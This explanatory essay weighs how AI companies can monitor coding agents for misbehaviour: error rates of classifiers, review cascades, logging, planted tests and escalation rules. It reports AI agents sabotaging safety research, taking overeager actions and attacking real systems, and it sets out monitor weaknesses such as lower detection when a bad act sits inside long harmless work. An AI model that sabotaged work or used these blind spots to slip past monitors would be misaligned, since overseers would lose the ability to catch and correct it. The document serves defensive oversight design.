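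The safety check in Claude Code's auto mode has two stages. According to Anthropic, the first blocks readily, with a false positive rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6% on real overeager actions. The second rechecks those blocks, which changes the rates to 0.4% and 17%. If the same rates applied to whole sessions in the example, the second stage would cut the flags from about 85,000 a day to about 4,100 and lose ten of the 93 bad sessions that the first had caught. That seems a good trade at this rate of misbehaviour. If one in five sessions were bad, the second stage would lose about 21,000 a day that the first had caught.

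Careful readers will also miss some misbehaviour. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people audited each research transcript three to six times, and their pooled reports at least partially identified 17 of 33 acts of sabotage. Two AI models, Astra and Fable 5.1, each matched that with two audits per transcript. AI auditors could therefore do much of the careful reading in a cascade, but according to the paper, their current accuracy would not be enough where sabotage is rarer.

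Random audits are too slow to be the main method. Ten reviewers reading 1,000 random sessions a day would find one bad session every ten days. Withdrawing the model is usually excessive, although that depends on the harm. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after finding attacks on real systems in only about one in 23,500 test runs. The attacks were serious, and pausing tests is much less disruptive than withdrawing a product.

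### One in a million

The company now has one bad session a day on average. With the same shared errors as before, a cascade would need 11 reviewers, who would read about 1,330 sessions for each bad one that reached them. The cascade would work if its two stages were independent, because they would leave about 100 sessions for a single reviewer. With shared errors, searching for anything suspicious is a poor use of reviewers' time. It's better to choose a few severe acts, such as copying the model's weights out of the company, and build a filter that uses little compute for each.

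If such a filter wrongly flags one session in 100,000, it produces ten false flags a day, and one reviewer could spend 48 minutes on each. The filter has to run on all traffic, because a monitor that checked a random 0.2% of sessions would find a bad one only about once every 500 days. It also has to flag few sessions. The first scan in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts flagged 1.9% of them. At that rate, this deployment would have 19,000 flagged sessions a day, and AI models would have to read those before people did.

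Finding the session afterwards isn't enough when an act is irreversible, and Anthropic calls its offline monitoring an unsuitable protection against such actions. Some of its other controls don't require anyone to judge whether an agent is misaligned, such as limiting how fast data can leave sensitive environments and requiring a second employee to approve access to model weights. Auto mode is also designed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside the company.

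Blocking doesn't have to interrupt much harmless work. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, the chance of three errors in a row would be about 1 in 16 million if errors were independent. Real errors will cluster more, because a second attempt often resembles the first. No single check is sufficient, though. When Anthropic tested its defences on its three main cybersecurity incidents, auto mode would have blocked two, while the company's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

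Asking people to approve every action works less well than auto mode. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, compared with 89% for auto mode. They rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

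With so few real cases, the company has to plant others to test whether its filters and reviewers work. Planted cases can also help improve them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into real coding sessions to test auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed.

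The company also needs complete logs so that it can search for misbehaviour nobody had thought of. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, for eleven months, stopped misuse filters from blocking contractors and also switched off the record of what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic could still search retained transcripts later, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic found no concerning misuse in the 62 that a classifier flagged outside planned tests. Logs should therefore keep running when a filter is off, and agents shouldn't be able to edit them.

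How long to keep logs is harder to decide, because longer storage reduces privacy. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Keeping data that long can reveal a campaign spread over many requests. But Anthropic didn't find its January cybersecurity incident until August, and found it only because it still had the transcripts.

### Which improvement matters at which rate

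The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how many reviewers the company would need to read every flag.

| Bad sessions | Original case | FPR cut to 0.1% | TPR raised to 99% | Ten million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1,880 | 1,808 | 2,060 | 18,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 189 | 100 | 198 | 1,890 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 | 11 | 101 | 1,009 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

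Cutting the FPR reduces the number of reviewers needed by 4% when one in five sessions is bad, by nearly half at one in 100, and by about 90% at one in 10,000 and one in a million. Raising the TPR doesn't reduce the number of reviewers, but it catches 18,000 more bad sessions a day at one in five, 900 more at one in 100 and nine more at one in 10,000. At one in a million, it catches one more every 11 days, which could still be the most valuable improvement if each case might do enormous harm.

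If the company has only ten reviewers and they read flags at random, the FPR matters even more. When one session in 10,000 is bad, they find about nine bad sessions a day. With the lower FPR they find 83, and with the higher TPR they find ten. With ten times the traffic they still find about nine, but out of 1,000 bad sessions instead of 100. Pramod and colleagues point out that review capacity determines the usable FPR. Ten reviewers can read 1,000 sessions a day, so to read every flag they need an FPR below 0.1% at a million sessions and below 0.01% at ten million.

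Changes to a monitor often improve one error rate and worsen the other. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) put a lightweight check in front of an AI auditor, so the auditor read only the actions that triggered the check. This reduced the text the auditor processed by 69% and cut the false positive rate from 11.8% to 5.9%, but it also lowered the true positive rate from 81.5% to 72.8%. In the example deployment, with misbehaviour in one in five sessions, the change would miss about 17,000 more bad sessions a day and avoid 47,000 false flags. At one in 10,000, it would miss nine more bad sessions a day and avoid 59,000 false flags. The test had only 68 safe runs, so the drop in false positives was four runs.

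A monitor's TPR may also be far below 90% in some situations, and raising it there could matter more than going from 90% to 99%. One of Anthropic's monitors caught 87% of the misbehaviour in a hard benchmark. It caught 63% when the researchers put a long stretch of harmless work before each case, and 32% when they added another long stretch afterwards. The 32% figure is probably too pessimistic for real use, where the monitor reads a session several times as it grows.

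### Starting without knowing the rate

A company with a new deployment can begin with the measures that make sense at every rate, which are complete logs and blocking of irreversible actions. It can then use a small review team to find out roughly how common misbehaviour is. Suppose that ten reviewers read 300 random sessions, 100 random flags, the 500 highest-ranked flags and 100 planted cases each day. If they recognise every bad session, and the ranking is as good as in the one-in-10,000 example, they can expect to find these numbers on the first day:

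| Bad sessions | In 300 random sessions | In 100 random flags | In the 500 highest-ranked flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 60 | 96 | About 500 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 48 | 488 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 42 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.009 | 0.4 |

The random flags quickly distinguish the first two rates from the others, and the highest-ranked flags distinguish one in 10,000 from one in a million. The total number of flags is much less useful, because the monitor would raise only 88 more flags a day if misbehaviour rose from one in a million to one in 10,000, and chance alone typically moves the total by about 100.

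All of these signs fail if the monitor doesn't recognise the misbehaviour. The random sessions protect against that, but slowly. At 300 a day, they have a 95% chance of including a bad session within one day if the rate is one in 100, and within 100 days if it is one in 10,000.

The company should decide in advance what would make it change the design. These limits are suggestions for the example monitor:

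| Observation | Change |
|---|---|
| Three or more serious cases in the first 30 random sessions | Stop the affected work, then repair or withdraw the model |
| Over a week, more than 25% of random flags are right | Read flags directly and use the catches to find causes |
| Over a week, fewer than 10% of random flags are right | Add a second stage and rank the queue |
| The ranked queue yields less than one case a day, and random audits are clean | Move reviewers to narrow filters and planted tests |
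| Reviewers or filters start missing more planted cases | Stop relying on recent clean results until someone finds out why |
| One confirmed severe act | Block that kind of act, search the logs and re-run the case |
| A new model, monitor or kind of task | Start the audit again |

The first rule would stop the deployment 96% of the time if one session in five were bad, and about 0.3% of the time if one in 100 were. The 25% and 10% limits correspond to about one bad session in 270 and one in 810. Between those rates, the company keeps its current design so that it doesn't switch back and forth by chance. It should also be slower to relax its checks than to tighten them. For example, before moving from direct review to a cascade, it could wait for ten days of random audits that find no misbehaviour, which would put the rate below one in 1,000.

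The rule about a single severe act applies whatever the rate of misbehaviour. In April, Anthropic wrote that it was less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. That is a reasonable way to ration effort when misbehaviour is common. But at a rate of one in a million, a strange but harmless failure may be the only warning a company gets, so the company should at least search the logs for similar cases.

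An incident at another company is also a reason to search. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records (Willison, 2026).
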